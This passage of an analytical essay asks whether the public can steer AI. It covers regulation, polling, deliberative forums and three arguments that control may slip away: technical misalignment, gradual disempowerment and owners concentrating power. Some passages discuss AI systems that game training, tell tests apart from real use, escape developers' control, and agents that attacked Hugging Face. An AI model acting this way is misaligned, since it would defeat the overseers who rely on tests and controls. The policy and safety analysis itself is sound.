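The public can help decide the detail even here. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American AIDS activists, many without scientific training, learned enough about drug trials to win changes in their design, as the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996). They knew things about living with the disease that the researchers had overlooked, much as Dewey would have predicted. But they were a small, highly motivated group, and the regulator still made the decisions.

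The comparison fails most clearly because an AI model, unlike a medicine, may change after approval. A regulator that had approved GPT-4o in March 2025 would have found a more flattering product on the market under the same name in April. That version lasted about a week, whereas a drug candidate, according to Amodei, typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system.

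Regulators could require fresh approval only for significant changes. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) proposes something similar for AI that government agencies use. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies, and the agency would then have to go through a new public process. For companion chatbots, a regulator might keep a fixed set of test conversations and repeat the full review whenever the answers shifted by more than an agreed margin. This test would miss changes caused by memory, which can alter a chatbot's behaviour towards a long-standing user even when the developer has changed nothing.

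The gap in the doctor's row also matters because a doctor knows the patient, has professional duties and can lose her licence. The nearest equivalent is the business that runs the companion app, which may earn more the longer its customers stay.

### What company leaders say

The heads of AI companies often say they should not be the ones to decide. In an interview broadcast on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and gave this as one reason for supporting regulation. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) uses the exchange to argue that representatives and markets should make such decisions and that nobody needs to put technology to a vote.

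Amodei has since been more specific about who should have power over the companies. In September 2026 he said that he would accept oversight by a combination of democratically elected governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He opposed a complete ban, partly because it would forgo medical cures and partly because other countries would build the technology anyway. Other remarks by AI executives are too general to commit their companies to much. On 25 November Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*. Altman had said earlier that month that people should keep control over their future, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned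 against handing society over to AI systems, according to NDTV's *Surrendering Human Control To AI?*.

Under Amodei's legislative proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for the ability to help with cyberattacks or making biological weapons, for loss of human control, and for automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those grounds. This is a fairly pure form of coarse control. Emotional dependence is not on the list, so companies would still decide how a chatbot treats a lonely user unless another law covered this.

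Amodei has also considered giving the public's representatives a say in the details. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) quotes him as suggesting that systems of representative government could have input into Claude's constitution, but adding that he would not do this today because legislation is so slow. Obsolete's main complaint is that the companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether anyone should build it. That ought to trouble supporters of delegation in particular, because whether to build a system is the broadest decision and the one they most clearly assign to the public. Legislators could still take up that question, since CBS News reports proposals that range from a ban on superintelligence to a mandatory "kill switch", but the companies are building in the meantime.

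### Delegates with ends of their own

Anyone who delegates a task faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. The principal, who wants something done, relies on an agent who has different interests and knows more about the work, so the agent can pursue its own ends without the principal noticing. (Here "agent" means any delegate, human or not.) Caputo cites a 1987 article by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that applied this idea to government agencies, which may become more expert than the politicians they answer to. Even judges can struggle to follow technical matters. Caputo recounts that Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations over a technical dispute about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

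With AI the problem arises at least twice, since the public relies on a regulator and the regulator relies on the companies. In the 2025 *60 Minutes* interview, Amodei said AI companies that kept quiet about risks could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them (CBS News, *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*). There is also a worry that the industry will capture the regulator. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and uses it against the company leaders who now ask for rules.

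Supporters of delegation reply that the public can narrow the gap without doing the delegate's work. Suppose a company saves 10 million dollars by skipping a safety test and would lose 50 million if anyone found out. Skipping the test pays, on average, unless the chance of discovery is above 20 percent (10/50). Audits and compulsory disclosure raise that chance, liability raises the loss, and none of these measures requires the public to understand the test.

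The reply is less convincing for slow, personal harms. If a chatbot makes someone dependent over many months, an auditor may miss it and a court may be unable to determine the cause. By the same calculation, if the chance of discovery were 1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed a billion dollars to deter the same company.

Supervision also takes time and effort. Caputo describes how the United States recently took three years and 700,000 public comments to change one number, its limit on fine-particle air pollution. He hopes that AI tools will let courts and citizens examine such records cheaply, though that would mean relying on AI to supervise the people who supervise AI. American regulators have also become less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters can now see more easily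 whom to blame for an agency's decisions, but a president with friends in the industry also has more influence over those decisions. The ruling makes it harder to design the safeguards Amodei wants against political favouritism in decisions to block a model.

What auditors can achieve also depends on the standard they apply. Anthropic has promised to admit independent evaluators, whom Amodei likens to food inspectors. He says they can verify whether a company follows the safety practices it has committed to. Food inspectors, however, enforce rules that a government wrote. Anthropic's evaluators could catch the company breaking a promise about emotional dependence, but they could do little if it had not promised enough. Somebody outside the company would have to write a stricter standard, in enough detail for an evaluator to tell whether a model meets it.

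## The view that control will slip away from the public

Detailed steering and delegation both assume that somebody can control how AI systems behave and that the public can influence whoever has that control. Some researchers expect developers to lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Others expect institutions to stop serving people once they no longer need people's work. Still others expect the owners of the systems to keep the important choices for themselves. Many pessimists believe more than one of these, but each could be true even if the other two were false.

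### Systems that developers cannot specify or check

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out the technical argument. MIRI is an American nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for around two decades. Its researchers start from the claim that AI is unlikely to stall at the level of the best human scientists. They argue that running an AI system on more hardware is easier than enlarging the human brain, whose size is limited by the birth canal. They expect weaker systems to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and stronger ones to fall well outside the human range.

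The first difficulty is specification, because a model can score well in training for the wrong reasons, like the image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A chatbot trained not to encourage emotional dependence would get the same training score whether it learned to support its users' independence or only to avoid the phrases that raters marked down.

MIRI's researchers think nobody today can predict in detail what a system far more capable than people would do. They don't find this uncertainty reassuring, because they believe most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people. Similarly, if a heater could be set anywhere between −200 and 1,000 degrees, most settings would kill everyone in the room. But developers don't pick goals at random. They train systems towards behaviour that people approve of, so MIRI's conclusion depends on training going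 wrong in ways that nobody catches.

Tests may well miss such failures. If a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), or 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. That estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise failures. A system more capable than its testers could undermine both assumptions by telling tests apart from real use or by producing work that they cannot judge. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* raises a similar concern about AI systems that develop other AI systems, because people would have to supervise a great deal of research that is hard to check. It also argues that automation will probably speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want).

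Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap, G = C(AI) − C(control), between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can do to understand, monitor and stop them. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control. They add that control may still be adequate as the gap widens, if the safeguards have margin to spare, and that a steady gap may already be unsafe. No agreed units exist for either quantity, so the formula cannot be used to measure how close anyone is to losing control.

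Some researchers have become less hopeful. Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind deserves some weight because he had been less alarmed than MIRI, but it doesn't replace evidence about the systems themselves.

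If the technical argument is right, a citizens' assembly could agree on an excellent rule about emotional dependence, but the developer could not reliably carry it out. Coarse control would last longer, because a government can ban a system without understanding it. MIRI therefore campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

### Institutions that no longer need people

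Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever plots against them. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need human work and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. The researchers suspect that this dependence may matter more than the deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

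The paper next argues that AI reduces this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI may compete for the complex tasks too. This could happen even if no company wants a world without workers, because a company that insists on human review of every decision may lose to faster rivals. People also have less reason to spend years training for a job that software may soon do, which adds to the pressure. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would be a poor guide to later pay.

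The paper then follows the effects through three parts of society.

- **The economy.** Labour has received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, people have less to spend and companies have less reason to produce what they want.
- **Culture.** An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them. This limit weakens once AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves. The paper gives a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.
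- **The state.** Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need helped push them to fund schools and extend political rights. AI could supply much of the revenue and do much of the work. Human soldiers and officials can also refuse an order, whereas an AI system that works as its commanders intend will not.

The last step in the argument is that these changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion in their favour. Attempts to fix one problem may also worsen another. For instance, a government could replace lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everybody an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law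 was.

In the milder outcome, people are rich but decide little. In the 19th century, Alexis de Tocqueville feared a power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" that would keep citizens in perpetual childhood. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which quotes him, argues that a single AI system could have the same effect while sincerely pursuing people's welfare, because its objective might barely penalize removing their power to overrule it. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to extinction. They believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

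### Would votes and property still work?

This view depends most on the premise that institutions serve people mainly because they need them. Even if AI did nearly all the work, people could still have votes, legal rights and property. The conclusion that the public will lose control follows only if these formal powers stop working once institutions no longer need people.

The paper's best evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Its government can ignore citizens as long as it keeps the elite and the army loyal. Norway does not fit the theory well, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody.

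*Memetic Capture* (2026) emphasises culture instead, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. On this account, voters might hand over power willingly. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but the 2014 book chapter it cites is thin support for so large a claim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage, in which people lose work to teams of humans and AI assistants before they lose it to AI alone. If the assistants distort the values these teams express in their work, but the teams still outcompete others because they are more efficient, important work could drift from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

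Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that wages may disappear but points out that income from capital would remain. The humans who own that capital could have AI systems invest it, and could keep paying for the culture they like. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers warned them. He concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either assume misaligned AI or end with a few humans in charge. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

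Kulveit replied beneath the post that the problem could still arise even if AI did what its developer wanted. Kulveit argued that property depends on a state to enforce it, so people who live on investments rely more heavily on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. A defender of the paper responded that someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but that this would no longer be true. Kulveit also rejected the idea that paying customers would keep culture in line, because culture shapes what customers want.

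The two also disagree about who is really in charge of an institution. Kulveit's reply predicts that a government's AI systems will serve the institution rather than the people nominally at its head. He compares them to Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name although the King no longer has much say over it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed and later kings gave way partly because they remembered his execution.

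Davidson's criticism narrows the argument more than it helps the public, because if only a few dozen people keep control, everybody else has lost it. More hopefully, he argues that millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed, so slightly misaligned systems might not stay that way for long. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* predicts that automation will favour capabilities over alignment. Which is right depends largely on whether people can check the alignment research that AI systems produce.

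The sociological objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects political movements, conflict and changes of attitude to redirect the process, perhaps before the most powerful systems arrive, because people act on what they expect. His criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and his colleagues, who discuss regulation and redistribution and explain why they might backfire, but their paper says little about organised resistance. However, strikes and mass protests work partly because employers and governments need the people who take part, so if AI reduces that need, resistance has to come early to be effective.

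### Owners who keep the choices

The argument from concentrated power starts from the assumption that AI systems will do what their owners want. The owners gain by deciding for themselves how the systems behave. For example, if a warmer chatbot keeps customers talking for longer, a public rule against emotional dependence may cost its owner money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how the economic power of AI owners could turn into political power, which would give them more influence over how AI develops and who benefits.

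Automation would also remove a check on the people at the top. Today, an executive who wants to do something outrageous needs engineers and managers to carry it out, and some of them may refuse or tell a journalist. With obedient AI systems, he would need fewer people. But owners compete and need customers, so the argument is weaker where people can easily switch to a rival.

Experts had this worry before ChatGPT was released. In the summer of 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked technology experts whether, by 2035, designers would build AI systems that let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56 percent of the 540 respondents said no and 44 percent said yes.

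The pessimists mainly argued that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to share control, that people like convenience and let opaque systems decide for them, and that the technology is too complex and changes too quickly for users to assert themselves. Some optimists expected regulation, social norms and digital literacy to catch up, as they thought these had with earlier technologies. Others thought that businesses would have to protect people's control to keep their customers, or that the amount of control would vary by setting. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, predicted that society would be asking "which humans are in control" rather than whether humans were.

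The percentages are weak evidence of what experts in general think, because the sample was not random. The organisers invited thousands of people and counted whoever answered, and they themselves called the canvass "nonscientific". The "yes" group included people who hoped for this outcome as well as people who expected it. The question was also about individuals' control over their own decisions, which can grow while the public's control over the systems shrinks.

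The written answers are more useful. In *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center's edition of the same canvass, the engineer Barrett Caldwell predicted that companies would offer people control but that most would accept the default settings, as they do with privacy. The companies would then still make most of the choices, without having to refuse anyone control.

### What each argument predicts

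All three arguments could explain a chatbot that still makes people dependent in 2030, so that outcome alone would not show which is right. The table lists predictions on which they differ.

| Argument | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | As systems become more capable, they break rules that their own developers sincerely tried to enforce | Developers go on predicting and verifying behaviour after systems surpass human experts |
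| Gradual disempowerment | People lose influence as institutions need them less, even where AI systems obey and many people own shares in them; eventually executives and officials lose influence too | Governments that live mainly on AI profits remain as responsive to voters as before |
| Concentrated power | Systems obey more and more exactly, but they obey their owners, who share only the choices that cost them little | Owners accept costly and binding public decisions that no law forces on them |

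An investigator of the chatbot case would therefore ask whether the company tried to prevent dependence and failed, could have prevented it but chose not to, or would have lost its business to a less scrupulous rival by preventing it. The company's internal records might settle this, though outsiders rarely see them. Assessing gradual disempowerment also requires evidence from whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the laws.

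A breakthrough in alignment would weaken the technical argument, but it could strengthen the argument from concentrated power, because AI systems would then reliably do what their owners wanted.

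## Can people form informed and steady preferences about AI?

The public can steer AI in detail or set broad limits on it only if people want something definite. If their answers change with the wording of a question, a company or campaign group can find a poll to support almost any rule. American pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026. Their results agree closely on the broadest questions but less on questions that offer a choice between policies, and few pollsters have asked how a chatbot should behave.

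### Too fast, and under human control

In a February survey of 5,119 American adults by Pew Research Center, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent said too slowly, 19 percent said at about the right pace and 16 percent were unsure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Months later, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64 percent thought AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought so in early May. Voters held similar views in 2023, when Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72 percent wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

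Agreement is even wider on human control. About 8 in 10 adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the question is easy to answer, because hardly anyone favours AI that escapes human control. Most also thought it highly important to protect workers, limit environmental harm and grow the economy, and they did not have to choose between these aims.

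Some pollsters include a trade-off in their questions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, or to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Only 9 percent chose faster development. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep.

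A majority of Americans also say they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, according to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives*. That is a reason to give them more control, but it doesn't show how they would use it.

Overall poll results on AI have stayed steady through a turbulent year. In September 2026, 53 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. But many people can change their answers without changing the overall result. If 100 of 1,000 respondents switch from "too fast" to "about right" and another 100 switch the other way, the percentages stay the same. The political scientist Philip Converse found much switching of this kind in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used repeated interviews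 with the same Americans. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

Party loyalty may also be dividing opinion in ways that the overall totals don't show. At the turn of June 2026, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the later Associated Press poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said so. President Trump had rejected calls for new safeguards between the two polls, though the pollsters' methods may explain some of the difference. Pew's evidence is cleaner because it asked the same question in 2024 and 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74 percent. The presidency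 had changed hands, so many people were probably judging the government more than AI.

Polls differ on which age groups worry most about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about its effect on society, with 48 percent expecting it to be negative, against 35 percent of those 65 and over. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by a group that advocates regulation, found the opposite pattern: 41 percent of those under 35 were more concerned than excited, against 73 percent of those 65 and over. Fox News found both patterns within six weeks. In its *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, younger voters were more likely to prefer a careful approach to a rapid one that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. In its *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?*, from January 2026, older voters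 were more likely to say that the use of AI was moving too fast. The questions differed, and age groups within a sample of 1,000 are small, so a politician could cite a poll to claim that either the young or the old are more worried.

### Slow down, pause or stop

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning about loss of control, and Amodei called for a slower pace. Several pollsters then asked people what should happen next. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Quinnipiac gave respondents four options. Public First, polling for Politico, asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The table compares their results with those of the AI Policy Institute and an earlier survey, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025).

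| Pollster, date and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Options included slowing down and stopping completely | Slowing down preferred; very few for a complete stop |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated, and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
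| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | Pause, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause until regulation is stronger | 67% support, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
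| AI Policy Institute, same survey | Ban on more powerful systems, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

Support for some kind of halt thus ranges from "very few" to about two-thirds. Much of the variation comes from the choices on offer, so it doesn't by itself show that people don't know what they want. A voter who prefers mandatory standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose the ban in one of the AI Policy Institute's pairings and reject it in the other without changing her mind. The institute's question about local data centres isolates this effect, because the description of the ban was identical both times. Fifty-seven percent chose the ban over a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent chose it over one with mandatory safeguards.

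A similar calculation makes the September polls easier to reconcile. Politico's respondents could not choose "slow down". Suppose everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would have chosen "pause" in Politico's. Then about 38 percent of those who chose "slow down" (18 of 47 percentage points) would also have had to choose "pause" to produce Politico's 48 percent. That is plausible, although nobody has asked the same people both questions. Support for a pause in Politico's poll was similar across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, ranging from 45.1 to 50.8 percent, according to irtafax (2026).

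Other answers are harder to reconcile. CBS News found that most Americans want to slow AI down and also think the United States must develop it faster than China does. Both are possible only if China slows down even more. In the December Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a "careful" approach to a "rapid" one aimed at staying ahead, but the word "careful" may have made that option more appealing. In *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, nearly three-quarters favoured slow, regulated development and just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause, so at least a third must have backed both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, but a legislator could not tell from the totals how long the pause should last or what should end it.

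Preferences also depend on facts that respondents get only from the question. Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, conducted before the arguments of September 2026. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. The researchers also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers. Support for strict rules was highest when the job losses in the question brought firms no extra profit, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. The description of the job losses affected answers at least as much as whether a person was on the left or the right.

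That is a sensible response, since a technology that creates jobs deserves different treatment from one that only destroys them. But economists disagree about which scenario is coming. Someone who wants strict rules in the first case and lenient ones in the third has a clear preference about outcomes, but needs a forecast to know which law to support.

### What people know about AI

Most surveys measure how much people think they know. In Pew's February survey, 48 percent of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 percent in December 2022. In March, 45 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, about the same as the 47 percent in April 2025. Use of AI has grown faster than people's sense of how much they know about it. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in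 Charge*, 72 percent of adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024.

Pew tested actual knowledge in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), giving about 11,000 adults six multiple-choice questions about where AI is used in daily life, such as in sorting email. Thirty percent answered all six correctly. The test predates most people's experience of chatbots, and recognising a spam filter as AI does little to prepare someone to write a model specification. A more relevant test would cover whether editing the specification changes a model already in use (it doesn't, until the developer trains or instructs the model differently), or whether a chatbot that says it missed its user is reporting a feeling.

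People's first associations with AI also suggest gaps in their knowledge. When Pew asked what type of AI came to mind first, 29 percent named chatbots, the most common answer, and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned AI agents. Five months later, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Of two respondents who want "AI" to slow down, one may be thinking of a chatbot that helps with homework and the other of a science-fiction robot, but a survey would count their answers as the same.

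People who have heard more about AI are more hopeful about it but not much less worried. Gottfried and colleagues found that among people who had heard a lot about AI, 20 percent expected a positive effect on society and 39 percent a negative one. Among those who had heard a little, the figures were 13 and 41 percent. The clearest difference was in "not sure" answers, which made up 8 percent of responses from those who had heard a lot and 16 percent from those who had heard a little. Views differed more between heavy users and people who did not use AI. In the February–March wave of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 23 percent of heavy users held positive views and 34 percent negative ones, compared with 11 and 46 percent of non-users.

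Using AI does not necessarily make people like it. Those who already like it may use it more, and richer Americans both use chatbots more and expect more personal benefit. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, at 66 percent, but also the most likely to expect harm. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement, with the largest decline among young adults.

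### Preferences about behaviour

There is much less evidence on how people want AI systems to behave. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States in March 2024. They asked respondents how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The averages were:

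| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to identify and reduce bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

American and German respondents cared more about accuracy and safety than about having AI promote an ideal of society. Americans put accuracy first, and Germans put safety first. Women rated safety about half a point higher than men did, with other characteristics held constant. Earlier research on social media often found that supporters of free speech resist moderation, but in this study they supported safety measures slightly more than other respondents did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a machine's output as speech in the same sense as a person's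 words.

These preferences are closer to a model specification than a wish to slow AI down, but they leave most trade-offs unresolved. Respondents could rate everything highly, and every average was above the midpoint of 4. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to come off an antidepressant. An accurate answer might help her do it without medical advice, and a cautious refusal might leave her to guess. A respondent who rated both accuracy and safety 6 has not said which reply they prefer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked people to think as customers choosing a service rather than as citizens making a rule.

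Rutgers asked about particular uses and got a firmer answer. Fewer than 1 in 10 Americans would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical treatment. A regulator could act on that, but would still have to decide what counts as supervision, since an official who approves 300 recommendations an hour isn't really supervising.

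Most people have no experience of emotional dependence on chatbots. In Pew's survey, 10 percent of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship. The Harvard Gazette cited polling that found 27 percent used them for "personal matters", a broader category, so the estimate depends on the wording. When Pew asked chatbot users about their relationships with other people, 13 percent said chatbots helped, 15 percent said they hurt, and 72 percent said neither. A majority could make rules for the small group who use chatbots for emotional support or companionship without knowing much about them, which is a good reason to inform people before asking what they want.

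### How a deliberative poll works

Comparing AI users with non-users cannot show how information affects opinion, because the two groups already differed. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s, avoids this problem by surveying the same people before and after they deliberate. Advisers from opposing sides check the briefing material for balance. Participants talk in small moderated groups and agree on questions, which experts with opposing views then answer in front of everyone.

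A control group answers the same questionnaire both times without deliberating. This matters for AI because a week's news can shift opinion. Suppose participants' support for a strict rule on emotional dependence rises from 40 to 55 percent, while the control group's rises from 41 to 46 percent because a lawsuit made the headlines. The estimated effect of deliberation is (55 − 40) − (46 − 41), or 10 percentage points.

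In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method for a Community Forum on generative AI, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The questions were far more specific than those in most polls. After deliberating, majorities thought chatbots should be able to draw on past conversations if users knew about it. Majorities also accepted chatbots that behave like humans on the same condition. A developer could turn either answer into a rule fairly directly.

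Those answers are now dated. ChatGPT did not yet remember past conversations when the forum met, so participants had to imagine what it would be like to spend a year confiding in one that did. Telling users that a chatbot isn't human also does little for someone who already knows that and has become attached anyway. Stanford's lab has since run an industry-wide forum on AI agents, where the harder question is how much people will let a system do before it has to ask them.

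The best evidence that the effects of deliberation can last comes from outside AI. In 2019 the experiment America in One Room brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, taxes, foreign policy and the environment. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin et al., 2024) reported that participants still differed from the control group a year later in how they intended to vote, and attributed this to greater political engagement. The result is encouraging for deliberation in general, but it is weaker evidence that opinions on a topic such as chatbot memory would last through a year in which the chatbots changed.

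Critics of deliberative polls also point out that people who don't take part remain uninformed. If 500 people study emotional dependence for a weekend and decide to allow warm, affectionate chatbots, millions of others may be appalled. Supporters can reply that juries also decide cases on evidence the public hasn't heard. But people accept juries partly because the law gives them authority, and no law gives that authority to a company's deliberative poll.

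### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful test would be to repeat the same deliberation with new participants. If two forums of 500 people each measure the same opinion, and about half the participants favour a rule, chance will usually make their results differ by no more than about 6 percentage points. Support of 52 percent in one forum and 55 percent in the other would suggest that an informed public has a view on the rule. If support were 52 and 35 percent, the participants were probably responding to something about the particular event, such as the choice of experts.

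The organisers should also vary details that ought not to affect the conclusions, such as who writes the briefing. Meta could prepare it for one forum and a group representing families harmed by chatbots could prepare it for the other, with the same independent advisers checking both. If the two forums still reached the same conclusions, it would be much harder to attribute them to whoever wrote the briefing. Questioning the participants again after a year would show whether individuals had kept their views, since the totals could stay steady even if many people changed their minds.

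To control chatbots in detail, the forums would need to judge actual replies as well as principles. Organisers could show participants 20 conversations in which a lonely user tries to log off, and ask whether each chatbot reply is acceptable. Agreement that "chatbots should not encourage dependence" would be of little use if one forum accepted the reply "I'll miss you" and the other rejected it.

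## Can conflicting preferences be combined into one set of rules?

Even well-informed people with steady views would disagree about how a chatbot should treat a lonely user. To write one rule for all of them, somebody has to choose a method for combining their preferences, and different methods can produce different results from the same preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of these methods, shows which problems are unavoidable and which depend on the method chosen.

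### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it is her only friend, and the public must choose its default reply. A *warm* reply is affectionate and keeps the conversation going. A *referral* is kind but suggests people she could contact. A *plain* reply reminds her that she is talking to software and returns to practical matters. Three groups of equal size rank the replies as follows:

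| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | Warm | Referral | Plain |
| Carers | Referral | Plain | Warm |
| Sceptics | Plain | Warm | Referral |

The Sceptics want software to behave like software, but if it has to discuss feelings, they would rather it be friendly than send people away.

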